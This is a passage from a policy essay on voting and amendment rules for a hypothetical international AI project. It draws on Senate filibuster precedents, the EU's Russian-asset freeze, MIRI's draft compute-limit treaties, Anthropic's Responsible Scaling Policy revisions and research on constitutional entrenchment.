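The older disputes also moved slowly. The American share at the World Bank took more than four decades to halve. Intelsat's members spent over two years in conference, the seabed rules were revised only after twelve years, and Japan left the whaling commission 36 years after the vote for a moratorium. The IMF's quota increase still lacked the necessary consents in August 2026, 32 months after the governors approved it. If Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead in AI is roughly right, the lead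 could change hands several times while members ratified a single amendment, and the new rules would then suit a balance of power that no longer existed.

Members of these organisations could also see most of what the others were doing. The IMF calculates quotas largely from published economic statistics, and outsiders can observe a satellite launch or a whaling fleet more easily than a training run inside a data centre. A member of an AI project might pull ahead without telling its partners. It would have reason to hide its lead while it still needed their chips, and to exaggerate it when threatening to leave. Faced with such a threat, the partners would have to decide whether to lower D without knowing whether the threat was real. The United States' partners at Intelsat did not have this problem, because they knew that the United States owned the rockets.

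## Changing a threshold without amending it

The seabed negotiators changed their rules openly, in a second treaty that any state could refuse to join. Members of an AI project might get the same result more quietly through bypass, which means changing what a threshold does without formally amending it. For example, the rules might still require eight votes out of ten for a deployment, but a smaller group has found a way to use a model without that many votes.

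### Four ways around a threshold

Suppose again that six of the ten members want to use a model which the other four oppose. With D = 8 and A = 8, the six can neither deploy it nor amend the rules. If the project settles its ordinary business by simple majority, they still have several options:

- They can reinterpret the rule, by deciding that "deployment" only ever meant release to the public and that use inside governments doesn't count.
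- They can move the decision into a category with a lower threshold, for example by calling the release a trial.
- They can change a technical definition, such as the level of ability at which a model needs a deployment vote at all.
- They can use budgets, appointments or emergency powers. They might cut the funding of the team whose tests give the critics their evidence, or declare an emergency that suspends the usual vote.

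Each of these takes six votes, so six votes are enough in practice, even though an amendment formally requires eight. D's protection therefore depends on the smallest number of votes that can achieve the same result by any route.

In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Yotam Gafni argues that one reason to doubt constitutions with a separate amendment rule is that people who control budgets, appointments and emergencies through ordinary votes can turn that rule into "a dead letter". Gafni allows for an exception if the founders draft the constitution carefully, but doesn't explain what careful drafting would involve.

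Requiring eight votes to overturn the chair's reading of a rule helps if the chair is strict, but if the chair rules that a release is only a trial, three supporters can keep that ruling in force. It would be safer to let any three members insist that a decision counts as a deployment. Three members can already block a deployment, so the other side would gain nothing by calling it something else. The drawback is that three members could also hold up a routine software update.

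Budgets are harder to protect. Founders could guarantee the testing team's funding for years ahead, but they would have to choose the amount before knowing what testing future models would cost.

### The Senate's simple-majority precedents

Barberà and Jackson described the United States Senate as (60, 67), because it takes 60 votes to end debate on most business and two-thirds to end debate on a change to the rules. But senators settle disputes about what the rules mean by a simple majority.

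The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, used this power on 21 November 2013, after Republicans had blocked several of President Obama's nominees. Reid claimed that a simple majority was enough to end debate on any nominee except one for the Supreme Court. The presiding officer followed the written rule and said that ending debate took 60 votes. Reid appealed to the full Senate. Senators can't debate an appeal at that stage, so the Republicans couldn't block it by prolonging debate, and the Senate overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48. The written rule still required three-fifths, but a simple majority could now end debate on almost any nominee.

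Reid's exception for the Supreme Court lasted less than four years. In April 2017 the Republicans, who now had the majority, followed the same steps to remove it, again by 52 votes to 48, so they could confirm Neil Gorsuch. Members of an AI project who bypass a threshold should likewise expect their opponents to use the same method later.

In September 2025 the Republicans set another precedent, by 53 votes to 45. It let senators confirm a large group of lower-level nominees in one vote, but did not lower a threshold. A week later they confirmed 48 together. Until then the minority could slow the process by making the majority deal with nominees one at a time. A majority in an AI project might do something similar by putting a disputed model into the same release vote as several popular ones.

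For nominations, Barberà and Jackson's pair turned out to be closer to (60, 51), a threshold of 60 votes that 51 votes could change. In their model, that threshold can survive only if there is no single alternative that 51 or more senators prefer.

That may have protected the 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills, which none of the three precedents changed. In January 2022 Democratic leaders tried to create an exception for a voting-rights bill. A simple majority would have been enough, but two Democrats joined all 50 Republicans to defeat it. The threshold survived because enough senators still wanted it, not because of the two-thirds rule. A deployment threshold with an easy bypass would likewise depend on its members' continued support.

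### A European freeze without unanimity

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 27 member states then had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, or it would end (Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies [SIEPS], 2025). Any one government could therefore end it by voting no.

On 12 December 2025 the member states moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article allows certain economic measures by qualified majority, which normally means 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population. Twenty-five states voted for the change and two against, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025). The two opponents, Hungary and Slovakia, were too few to block it,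 because blocking a qualified majority normally takes at least four states.

The new measure also reversed the default. The assets now stay frozen until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets*. Opponents would presumably need a qualified majority of their own to end the freeze early.

Whether this was lawful depends largely on its purpose. Supporters pointed to exceptional circumstances and serious economic risks. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze was still mainly foreign policy, which normally requires unanimity, and that using Article 122 for it violated the treaties. A remark by one official supports that argument. According to bne IntelliNews' *EU to indefinitely freeze Russia’s frozen assets to dodge Hungarian veto*, the official told the Financial Times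 that the aim was to protect Europe's leverage in peace talks and to avoid "allowing Budapest to undermine our position". This diplomatic aim seems to explain the timing and the choice of procedure, though the measure could also have had an economic one.

The EU has a court that can rule on such disputes, which an AI project might not have. Even in the EU, a legal challenge does not by itself suspend a measure. A court could unfreeze assets years later, but it could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

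A bypass can also hurt the majority later. SIEPS warns that states which strongly opposed the change may block future decisions that require unanimity, and that Article 122 involves weak democratic control and little transparency. The outvoted members of an AI project could retaliate in the same way if the majority still needed their votes or chips.

In this case the majority used a bypass to keep a restriction in place. Members of an AI project might be tempted to do the same if its pauses expired unless renewed. If renewal required a unanimous vote of ten members, one member could block it even if the other nine feared the model. Those nine would then have a strong motive to find another rule that let them prolong the pause.

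### Six votes to raise a computing limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two draft treaties. The first appeared in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft limits the computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training.

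Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency, which can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour. Runs below 10²² need no approval.

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft makes voting procedures very hard to change. Article XIV requires an amendment, which a third of the parties must agree to consider and every party must then accept. The process is quicker if the agency's executive council recommends the amendment, which then passes unless any party rejects it within 90 days.

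The computing limits are much easier to change, because the draft treats them as technical details. *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It creates a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members, each with one vote. If the council can't reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten members, so six votes can be enough to raise the limit worldwide. Even fewer could be enough if "present and voting" has its usual meaning, which excludes abstentions.

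An exemption for a specific activity, such as medical AI, requires two-thirds of the council, which means ten votes if all 15 members count, or seven if only those present count and ten attend. Letting one medical project exceed the limit is therefore harder than raising the limit for everyone. Six members who lacked the votes for an exemption would have a reason to propose a higher limit instead.

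They could not do this alone, because the proposal must come from the agency's Director-General. Appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds of the council, so a bare majority can't install a more cooperative one. The draft also requires an amendment for any "fundamental" revision of an article's purpose. Setting a limit higher than anyone could reach would surely count as fundamental, but a tenfold increase might not, and Article XIV does not specify who decides.

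The quorum rule also lets opponents block a change by staying away. If nine members support a higher limit and six oppose it, the six lose when everyone votes. But if the six stay away, the remaining nine are too few for a valid vote. Six members can block a lower limit in the same way.

Emergency powers are another weak point. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. Article III does not stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31. Six council members who prevented a recall could then keep in force an emergency limit that a majority of the full council opposed. One sentence forbidding repeat orders would close this gap.

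### Two countries instead of fifteen

The institute's second draft, by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, replaces the 15-member council with one that starts with only the United States and China, which can admit others later. The council acts by consensus, and any member can veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body.

| Decision | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
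| Change the computing limits | A majority of council members voting | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Exempt a specific activity | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the deadline | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
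| Change the voting procedures | Every party must accept | Both countries must agree |

Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council partly by the two countries' existing power over AI. They also argue that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes. Under the September draft, the other 13 council members could have outvoted both countries on the computing limits, and neither country would be likely to accept that.

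The November draft largely removes the two leaders' motive to bypass each other. Each can block both technical changes and amendments, so neither gains by relabelling one as the other. But the other parties, which could veto amendments under the September draft, can now only make recommendations. A party that dislikes an amendment can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable.

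The default for medium-sized training runs also changes. Silence no longer counts as approval, and training requires written consent. This makes it harder to start a run but not easier to stop one. The technical body can order a pause, but either country can veto its decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. The United States could therefore cancel a pause on an American run. In effect, both starting and halting a run require the consent of both countries, which is far from D = 8 and P = 3.

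What a computing limit allows can also change without a vote. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. If that trend continued, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit a year later. After two years, the limit would allow models as capable as those that once took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

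The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which should slow this down. But if the research continued anyway, the members would have to keep cutting the limit to preserve its original effect. Scher and colleagues say that the need for consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the same vetoes let either country block a cut, so a country that pulled ahead in training methods could loosen the agreement by refusing to lower the limit.

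### Anthropic's pause commitment

No government has tested these drafts, but companies have written pause rules for themselves and then revised them as their models improved. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous ability in advance and matched each with required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

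The policy contained an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent protection. That exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the pause commitment was binding.

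Anthropic also changed definitions close to when they would apply. In May 2025, the same month it activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the definition of the matching security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said the relevant dangers did not require that protection.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not yet reached one of the danger thresholds in its policy, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later a new version of the policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding one, AI that could fit two years of progress into one year. The timing shows how much can depend on a threshold's definition once a model is close to it, though it doesn't prove that the company was avoiding the old threshold.

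That new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped the general commitment to pause. The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

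Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in an announcement: tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger level, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

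Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay, which depended on its competitors. It promised to delay a highly capable model until it had a strong safety case, provided it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It also promised to delay if every competitor that would soon have such a model had strong safety measures and Anthropic's were worse. Neither promise applied if a competitor without strong safety measures was close behind. A capability shift could therefore change whether the commitment applied without anyone amending the text.

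Critics thought the revision made any such promise less valuable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. A board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

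Williams and Freund first criticised Anthropic's revised policy, then came to view it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies. But they had never thought a pause likely, and preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They also valued Anthropic's new public risk reports, although the company still largely assesses itself. Their argument is reasonable for a promise that was already conditional, but it would be dangerous as a general principle, because any member that wanted to escape a threshold could say it had never been realistic.

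The policy is easy to amend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The February version requires the trust's explicit approval for decisions to proceed that rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. But because the board only has to consult the trust on amendments, it could change this requirement without the trust's consent.

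Anthropic has used the procedure often. It records that five versions of the policy took effect between February and July 2026, the last on 8 July. Some changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

The company still paused after dropping the commitment. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and on 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause followed growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, and the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause in AI development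 infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to set the pace.

This history can show how a promise made in advance holds up as the time to keep it approaches, but not how ten governments would vote, because Anthropic has no partners with a right to block its amendments. Anthropic also changed its policy openly and by its own procedure, so the February revision was an easy amendment rather than a way around the amendment process.

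A treaty that bound all the serious competitors would answer Anthropic's main argument for the change, but the argument would still apply if a capable country stayed outside. Tests of ability would also remain unclear, so members that had agreed to pause at a certain level could disagree about whether a model had reached it, and those who wanted to continue would not need to amend the rule. Scher and colleagues chose computing limits partly because computation is easier to measure than ability, but those limits need regular updates, which a single veto can prevent.

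## Whether strict amendment rules protect or entrench

Anthropic could easily rewrite its commitment to pause, and did so as the commitment came closer to applying. The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because a single veto could keep a computing limit in place after better training methods had made it useless. Founders of a joint project would want an amendment threshold, A, that avoids both problems.

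A strict amendment rule protects a deployment threshold when it stops a temporary coalition from changing the threshold, and entrenches it when the threshold stays in place after the reasons for it have gone. The same rule can do either, and a single vote isn't enough to tell which. Suppose a ten-member body needs eight votes to deploy (D = 8) and eight to change that threshold (A = 8), and six members want to lower D to 7. The other four can block them whether the six want the change because they are impatient after a rival has pulled ahead or because ten years of safe releases have persuaded them that D = 8 was too cautious.

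### A test based on repeated votes

Levinson and Sachs, in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), raise the question of how to distinguish entrenchment from ordinary democratic politics. One could ask whether the old threshold still does more good than harm, but that is exactly what the members disagree about. It is easier to look at who opposes the threshold, and for how long. A blocked amendment points to entrenchment if it meets two conditions:

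- A majority of members support it in repeated votes, over a period long enough for the lead in AI to change.
- That majority includes members that are ahead and members that are behind.

If support instead comes mainly from members in one position and fades when their position changes, the strict rule has protected the threshold. Neither condition depends on D = 8 having been right originally.

By this test, the three-quarters rule at the International Whaling Commission protected the moratorium. A bare majority declared the moratorium unnecessary in 2006, but twelve years later Japan and its allies were clearly in the minority. The IMF's quota increase looks more like entrenchment, although it concerns money and not a voting threshold. Members with most of the quotas had consented to it by late 2025, and none of them stood to gain a larger share, but it was still blocked months later.

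The test cannot show that a lasting majority is right, since ten governments might all become complacent after several years without an accident. It is also of little use if the same member stays ahead throughout. It shows only whether opposition to a threshold has outlasted the circumstances that may have produced it, which a single vote cannot show.

### Reasons to make amendment hard

Pressure to loosen the thresholds may be strongest just after a member pulls ahead, when the leader has more to earn from an early release and its partners have learned how far behind they are. If a bare majority can change the rules, it may do so before anyone knows whether the shift will last. France, for example, sets its electoral system by ordinary legislation, and Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, notes that it switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back to plurality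 voting in 1986.

Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy. A central bank wants people to expect low inflation, but once they have agreed wages with that expectation, it is tempted to allow more inflation to raise employment. People who foresee this won't believe the bank's promise of low inflation. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Dal Bó (2006), in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, looks for a way to get the same result through a committee's voting rule.

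The earlier working paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), shows that a committee chosen at random can behave like Rogoff's banker if changing policy requires a well-chosen supermajority. The committee resists everyday temptation but can still respond to a large shock. If people choose the committee's voting rule by simple majority, they adopt the supermajority that gives the median voter's preferred mix of commitment and flexibility. Dal Bó uses this to explain why constitutional reform usually takes a supermajority. By the same reasoning, six founders out of ten could sensibly vote for A = 8, even though that rule might later block changes they want.

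The analogy is weaker for capability shifts than for economic shocks. A recession affects most of a country at once, so a committee that reaches a supermajority is probably responding to a real change. A capability shift divides members, and the number of votes it changes may depend more on who is ahead than on how dangerous the models are. After an economic shock, a strict rule only has to outlast a brief temptation, but the pressure that follows a capability shift may not fade. Laggards are likely to stay impatient while they are behind, and a compounding lead gives the leader more reason to loosen the rules each year.

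A second reason for strictness is that some releases can't be undone. The harm ratio *r* gives a rough measure of the stakes, with the harm of an unwanted halt to one member set at 1. If D stays at 8 when it should be lower, the project blocks releases that have at most seven supporters, so blocking each one does at most 7 units of harm. If D stays at 8 when it should be higher, the project allows releases with eight supporters and two opponents, for a net harm of 2*r* − 8. This is 2 if *r* = 5 and 12 if *r* = 10, and it has no upper limit as *r* rises.

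Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to make the deployment threshold D hard to lower, but not to make it hard to raise. An ordinary amendment threshold treats both changes alike, so it would also stop members from raising D in response to newly discovered dangers. This reasoning would change if an outside rival were about to overtake the project, because a halt might then do damage that was just as hard to reverse.

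Supporters of strict rules also argue that governments won't join unless they expect the thresholds to hold. The seabed convention's review clause, for example, helped keep the United States from joining. But some members want assurance that the terms can change, as Intelsat's weaker members did. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out of an AI agreement, since their assessments of the risks and benefits are likely to change quickly. He also thinks they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

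These positions are compatible. A government wants security for the rules that protect it and a way to change the ones that don't. Founders can partly provide both by setting different amendment thresholds for different rules, such as unanimity for removing a member's votes and eight votes for changing D and P.

### What a strict rule can cost

The founders would have to choose D before anyone had run such a project, so they might well choose badly. Suppose that most members have lowered their estimate of *r* from 3 to 2 and now want D = 7. The change matters only when exactly seven members favour a release. If *r* is really 2, blocking that release means the seven supporters lose 7 and the three opponents are spared 6, for a net loss of 1. If *r* is really 3, the opponents are spared 9, for a net gain of 2. So keeping D = 8 is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the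 new estimate is wrong. That much doubt might be justified when a lead is only a few months old, but would be hard to justify after ten years of evidence.

How members adopted a rule may also affect how much protection it deserves. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that it is unconstitutional in the United States, and usually undesirable, for legislatures to protect ordinary statutes from repeal by their successors. They make an exception for symmetric entrenchment, in which passing a law takes the same supermajority as repealing it. The difficulty of passing the law should improve its quality, which helps compensate for the difficulty of repealing it. Without symmetry, they think, legislators are probably just protecting their own preferences from future voters.

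A treaty that all ten founders ratify would meet this standard, even if A = 10. But governments ratify a treaty as a package, and one that dislikes D = 8 might still sign to get access to the joint models. Unanimous ratification is therefore weaker evidence of support for each threshold than for the treaty as a whole.

A strict rule also gives bargaining power to holdouts. Suppose an amendment would make nine members better off by 5 each and the tenth worse off by 2. If amending takes all ten votes (A = 10), the tenth member can demand anything from 2 to 45 for its vote. If it takes nine (A = 9), the others can ignore it. If two members oppose the amendment at A = 9, the other eight need only one of them and can make them compete, because whichever refuses to sell its vote may lose 2 and be paid nothing. The two can avoid this only if they trust each other to hold out. Moving from ten votes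 to nine therefore removes most of a single holdout's power while still protecting any two members that stick together.

If bargaining cost nothing, holdouts wouldn't stop a worthwhile amendment, because the members who gained could compensate those who lost. The amendment threshold would affect only who got paid. Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, acknowledges this but assumes that bargaining is costly, which is safest to assume for large electorates. Ten governments could bargain more easily than ten million voters, although they might not know what a secretive partner would accept.

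Strict amendment rules preserve vetoes and vote shares as well as other provisions. The World Bank's 85% rule now protects an American veto that the original rule would have ended. In the United States, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. Gilbert points out that strict rules make the first draft more important, because a provision far from what most people want can stay in force. Gilbert adds that this gives special interests a strong incentive to get their own provisions included, such as the clause on caging pregnant pigs in Florida's constitution.

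Relaxing the rules for amending voting shares would let a majority strip other members of their votes. Founders could instead write a formula into the treaty that recalculates the shares every few years, with a cap on the largest share. The shares would then change without an amendment, and no member could hold up the recalculation to extract a concession.

### Small steps that never catch up

Gilbert argues that strict rules both delay change and keep each change small. In the model, each of seven voters has a favourite policy on a line, such as a speed limit, and prefers proposals closer to it. If a change takes four votes, the law ends up at the middle voter's favourite. If it takes five, any law between the third and fifth voters' favourites is stable. If it takes six, any law between the second and sixth voters' favourites is stable.

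When a law falls outside the stable range, the least dissatisfied member of the coalition limits how far it can move. Gilbert gives the example of a 1% tax and three legislators who want 2%, 10% and 20%. Under majority rule, the legislator who wants 10% will accept anything below 19%, so the rate can go to 10%. Under unanimity, the legislator who wants 2% will reject any rate of 3% or more.

Now suppose the legislators raise the rate to 2.5%, and then each wants one percentage point more than before. They can raise it again, perhaps to 3.4%, but the middle legislator now wants 11%. If opinion keeps moving in this direction, the law changes as often as it would under majority rule but never approaches what the middle legislator wants. Gilbert calls this entrenchment failure, because the strict rule produces neither stability nor popular laws.

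A limit on training computation could change in the same way, through frequent small increases that satisfy almost nobody. This is less of a problem for D in a project of ten, because D can't change by less than one vote.

In Gilbert's theory, constitutions are most likely to fail when opinion moves slowly but steadily in one direction. A sudden change does less damage because it can leave a law far outside the stable range, which makes room for a large amendment. A fast capability shift might therefore be safe, but only if it changes nearly everyone's opinion. If lowering D takes nine votes, the second most cautious member determines how far it can fall, even if the eight less cautious members have changed their minds completely.

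Gilbert's main historical example is the French Fourth Republic, which was notorious for unstable governments. A reform movement that began in 1950 sought, among other things, a stronger executive. Four years of argument produced only minor amendments, and the constitution collapsed during the Algerian crisis of 1958. The case fits the theory, but a colonial war that threatened a military takeover might have brought down a more flexible constitution too.

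Gilbert also looked at American ballots on which voters faced two conflicting proposals about the same law. The proposal closer to the existing law got more votes in 24 of 37 cases. Chance alone would produce 24 or more about one time in twenty, so this is modest support for the idea that small changes attract broader coalitions, but it doesn't show that strict rules cause constitutions to collapse.

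*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) distinguishes amendment costs that depend on the size of the change from fixed costs, which are the same for every amendment. High fixed costs make small amendments especially wasteful. They weaken the case for strict rules, because strict rules encourage minor changes when an outdated law needs one major change. An AI project would have high fixed costs if ten parliaments had to ratify each amendment.

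A package deal can get around the problem. A member that would reject a large cut in D might accept it in exchange for more chips or a guaranteed share of the profits. Gilbert therefore recommends making major constitutional changes through conventions, where delegates can bargain over many subjects at once. France adopted the constitution of its Fifth Republic in a single vote on the whole text. A joint project could similarly schedule a conference where members can renegotiate all the rules together.

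If no package is available, frustrated members may bypass the amendment rule. Gilbert notes that judges have more freedom to interpret a law when it is hard to amend, because nobody can easily overrule them. A project with a very high A would likewise give more power to whoever decides what counts as a deployment.

### What 790 constitutions show

All these arguments assume that a higher amendment threshold means fewer amendments. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, casts doubt on this. They studied 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant relationship between a constitution's amendment rules and how often it was amended. In many cases, stricter rules were associated with more frequent amendment in their estimates. A country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous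 constitution, was a better predictor.

Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, also note that measures of a constitution's strictness often fail to predict its amendment rate. Gilbert compares Alabama and Japan, which both require a supermajority in two legislative chambers and a majority of voters. Alabama amended its constitution about eight times a year, while Japan had never amended the one it adopted after the Second World War. Gilbert suggests that people in Alabama may agree more. If so, founders who expect deep disagreement can rely on a lower A, because seven votes may be as hard to find in a divided project as nine in a united one.

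Tsebelis thinks Ginsburg and Melton's negative result comes from their method. They include dictatorships, which can ignore their own constitutions, and count trivial amendments alongside major ones. Their measure of culture also leaves less for the amendment rules to explain, because amendment rates under an old constitution partly reflect similar rules. Tsebelis instead studied 94 democracies and asked experts on each country to grade its amendments by importance.

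In that sample, countries with strict rules rarely made important amendments. Countries with lenient rules made more on average but varied widely, because some had no wish to change anything. Tsebelis concludes that strict rules are enough to make amendments rare, but lenient rules don't guarantee frequent ones. Founders of an AI project who choose a low A therefore wouldn't necessarily see constant amendments, but those who choose a high A should expect very few, even of the kind they would have welcomed. A new project also has no previous constitution, so it has no established habits of amendment to moderate the effect of its rules.

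The evidence on whether strict rules cause collapse is thinner. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required unanimity for amendments. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that it was never amended, and the country replaced it within a decade. Gilbert cites research finding that constitutions tend to be short-lived if they are very easy or very hard to amend. Tsebelis doubts that very easy amendment shortens a constitution's life, partly because the research inferred flexibility from how often constitutions were amended. Of nine democratic constitutions that Tsebelis lists as more than a century old, six are easy to amend and three are hard. But that list leaves out every constitution that failed, so it can't show which kind lasts longer.

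### Six votes to tighten, nine to loosen

Because an unwanted release may do far more harm than an unwanted halt, founders might make the thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose that raising D or lowering P takes six votes, while lowering D or raising P takes nine:

| Amendment | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten (raise D or lower P) | 6 | 5 |
| Loosen (lower D or raise P) | 9 | 2 |

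Starting from D = 8 and P = 3, six worried members can now move to D = 10 and P = 1. The other four can't stop them, because blocking a tightening takes five. After that, any one member can prevent a release or withdraw a model.

Restoring D = 8 and P = 3 takes nine votes, so the four who opposed the change would have to win over five of the six who made it. If only four of the six changed their minds, eight members would want the old thresholds back, one short of the nine needed. Six members can therefore create a rule that any two of them can keep in force against the other eight.

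To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that each year each member has a 30% chance of being alarmed enough to want D = 10 and otherwise wants D = 8, independently of the other members and of earlier years. Six or more members would be alarmed in about one year in 21. If six votes could also undo the move to D = 10, the project would be at D = 10 about 5% of the time. If undoing it took nine votes, each episode would last nearly seven years on average, and that share would rise to about 24%. Real alarms would spread from one government to another and last longer than a year, so these percentages are only illustrative.

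The rule could discourage caution, even if its founders wanted tightening to be easy. A member that was alarmed by a test result but expected to know more in six months might support a temporary increase in D. If it knew that two holdouts could make the increase permanent, it might vote no. Stricter thresholds also help members with motives other than caution. At P = 1, a government that wanted to sabotage the project could shut down every model.

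Rappaport and McGinnis's principle suggests a remedy, although they wrote about statutes. Members could require nine votes to go below the founding threshold of D = 8, which all ten had accepted, but only six to repeal anything that six votes had added. The worried members could still raise D to 10 at once, and a majority could bring it back to 8 once the alarm had passed.

Founders would also have to define what counts as a tightening. An amendment that raised D to 9 and P to 4 would make releases harder to approve but also harder to withdraw, and its supporters could call it a tightening to pass it with six votes. A safe definition would require nine votes for any amendment that loosened either threshold. It would also have to keep D + P above ten so that the two thresholds stayed compatible.

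*Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* studies a one-directional rule of this kind for government borrowing, under which a government can run a deficit only if a supermajority in parliament approves. Under certain conditions, this works better than either a strict limit or no limit. But when the governing majority is large, bargaining for the extra votes can distort spending and leave the public worse off. Members of an AI project might similarly win the ninth vote for a loosening by offering favours unrelated to safety.

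### Delays and second votes

A waiting period is a more direct way to stop a temporary coalition than a high amendment threshold, because it requires support to last, while a threshold only requires it to be large. In Nevada, voters must approve a citizens' initiative to change the constitution at two consecutive elections. Delaware requires a supermajority in two successive legislatures to amend its constitution.

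Suppose a project lets six members lower D if they win two votes a year apart, and each member has a 30% chance in any year of being impatient enough to want a lower D, again independently. The chance that six or more are impatient in both years is about 0.22%. If the project instead required eight votes once, the chance of lowering D in any given year would be about 0.16%. The two rules therefore give similar protection against passing moods, but six members who permanently wanted D = 7 would get it after a year under the first rule and never under the second.

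Two votes a year apart also apply the repeated-vote test, provided the lead can change within a year. By Finke's estimate of the American lead, China could in principle catch up between the votes. Longer leads would require a longer interval. A second vote does not help if the impatience has a lasting cause, such as a leader that keeps pulling further ahead.

In Greece, according to Tsebelis, a new electoral law applies at the next election if two-thirds of parliament support it, and otherwise only at the election after that. A governing party without broad support can still change the rules, but it can't be sure of benefiting. An AI project could similarly let nine members lower D immediately and six to eight lower it after two years. A coalition of new leaders would have to vote without knowing which of them would still be ahead when the lower threshold took effect.

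Changes that tighten the rules should be able to take effect immediately. If members announced that D would rise from 8 to 9 in two years, developers would have a strong reason to push risky releases through before then. Delays also don't keep members in the project, and a leader that wanted to release a model this year might leave rather than wait.

### Reviews, expiry and the rules that apply afterwards

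A scheduled review forces members to discuss the thresholds on a fixed date, so a member that benefits from the old rules can't block the discussion. But if the old rules continue when the review ends without agreement, as they would have at Intelsat, the members that prefer those rules lose nothing by refusing to agree.

An expiry clause shifts the burden to members that want to keep the rules. The effect depends on what replaces them. In an earlier example, a leader that favoured every release got 46 per round under D = 8, while its nine partners got 16 each on average. It could get 60 by leaving, and if it then released every model it built, each partner would get −20. Suppose that D = 8 is about to expire and that renewing or replacing it requires the leader's consent:

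| What applies on expiry | Leader's payoff | Average partner's payoff | Highest D the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old thresholds stay in force | 46 | 16 | 8 |
| Each member acts alone | 60 | −20 | 7 |
| Simple majority (D = 6, P = 5) | 90 | −7 | 6 |
| No releases until the members agree | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The members and their preferences are the same in every row, but the highest threshold the partners can obtain ranges from 6 to 10. If the default is simple majority, the leader can wait for the old rules to lapse. If the default is a ban on releases, the leader needs a new agreement more than anyone, and it would accept even D = 10, which gives it a payoff of only 4.

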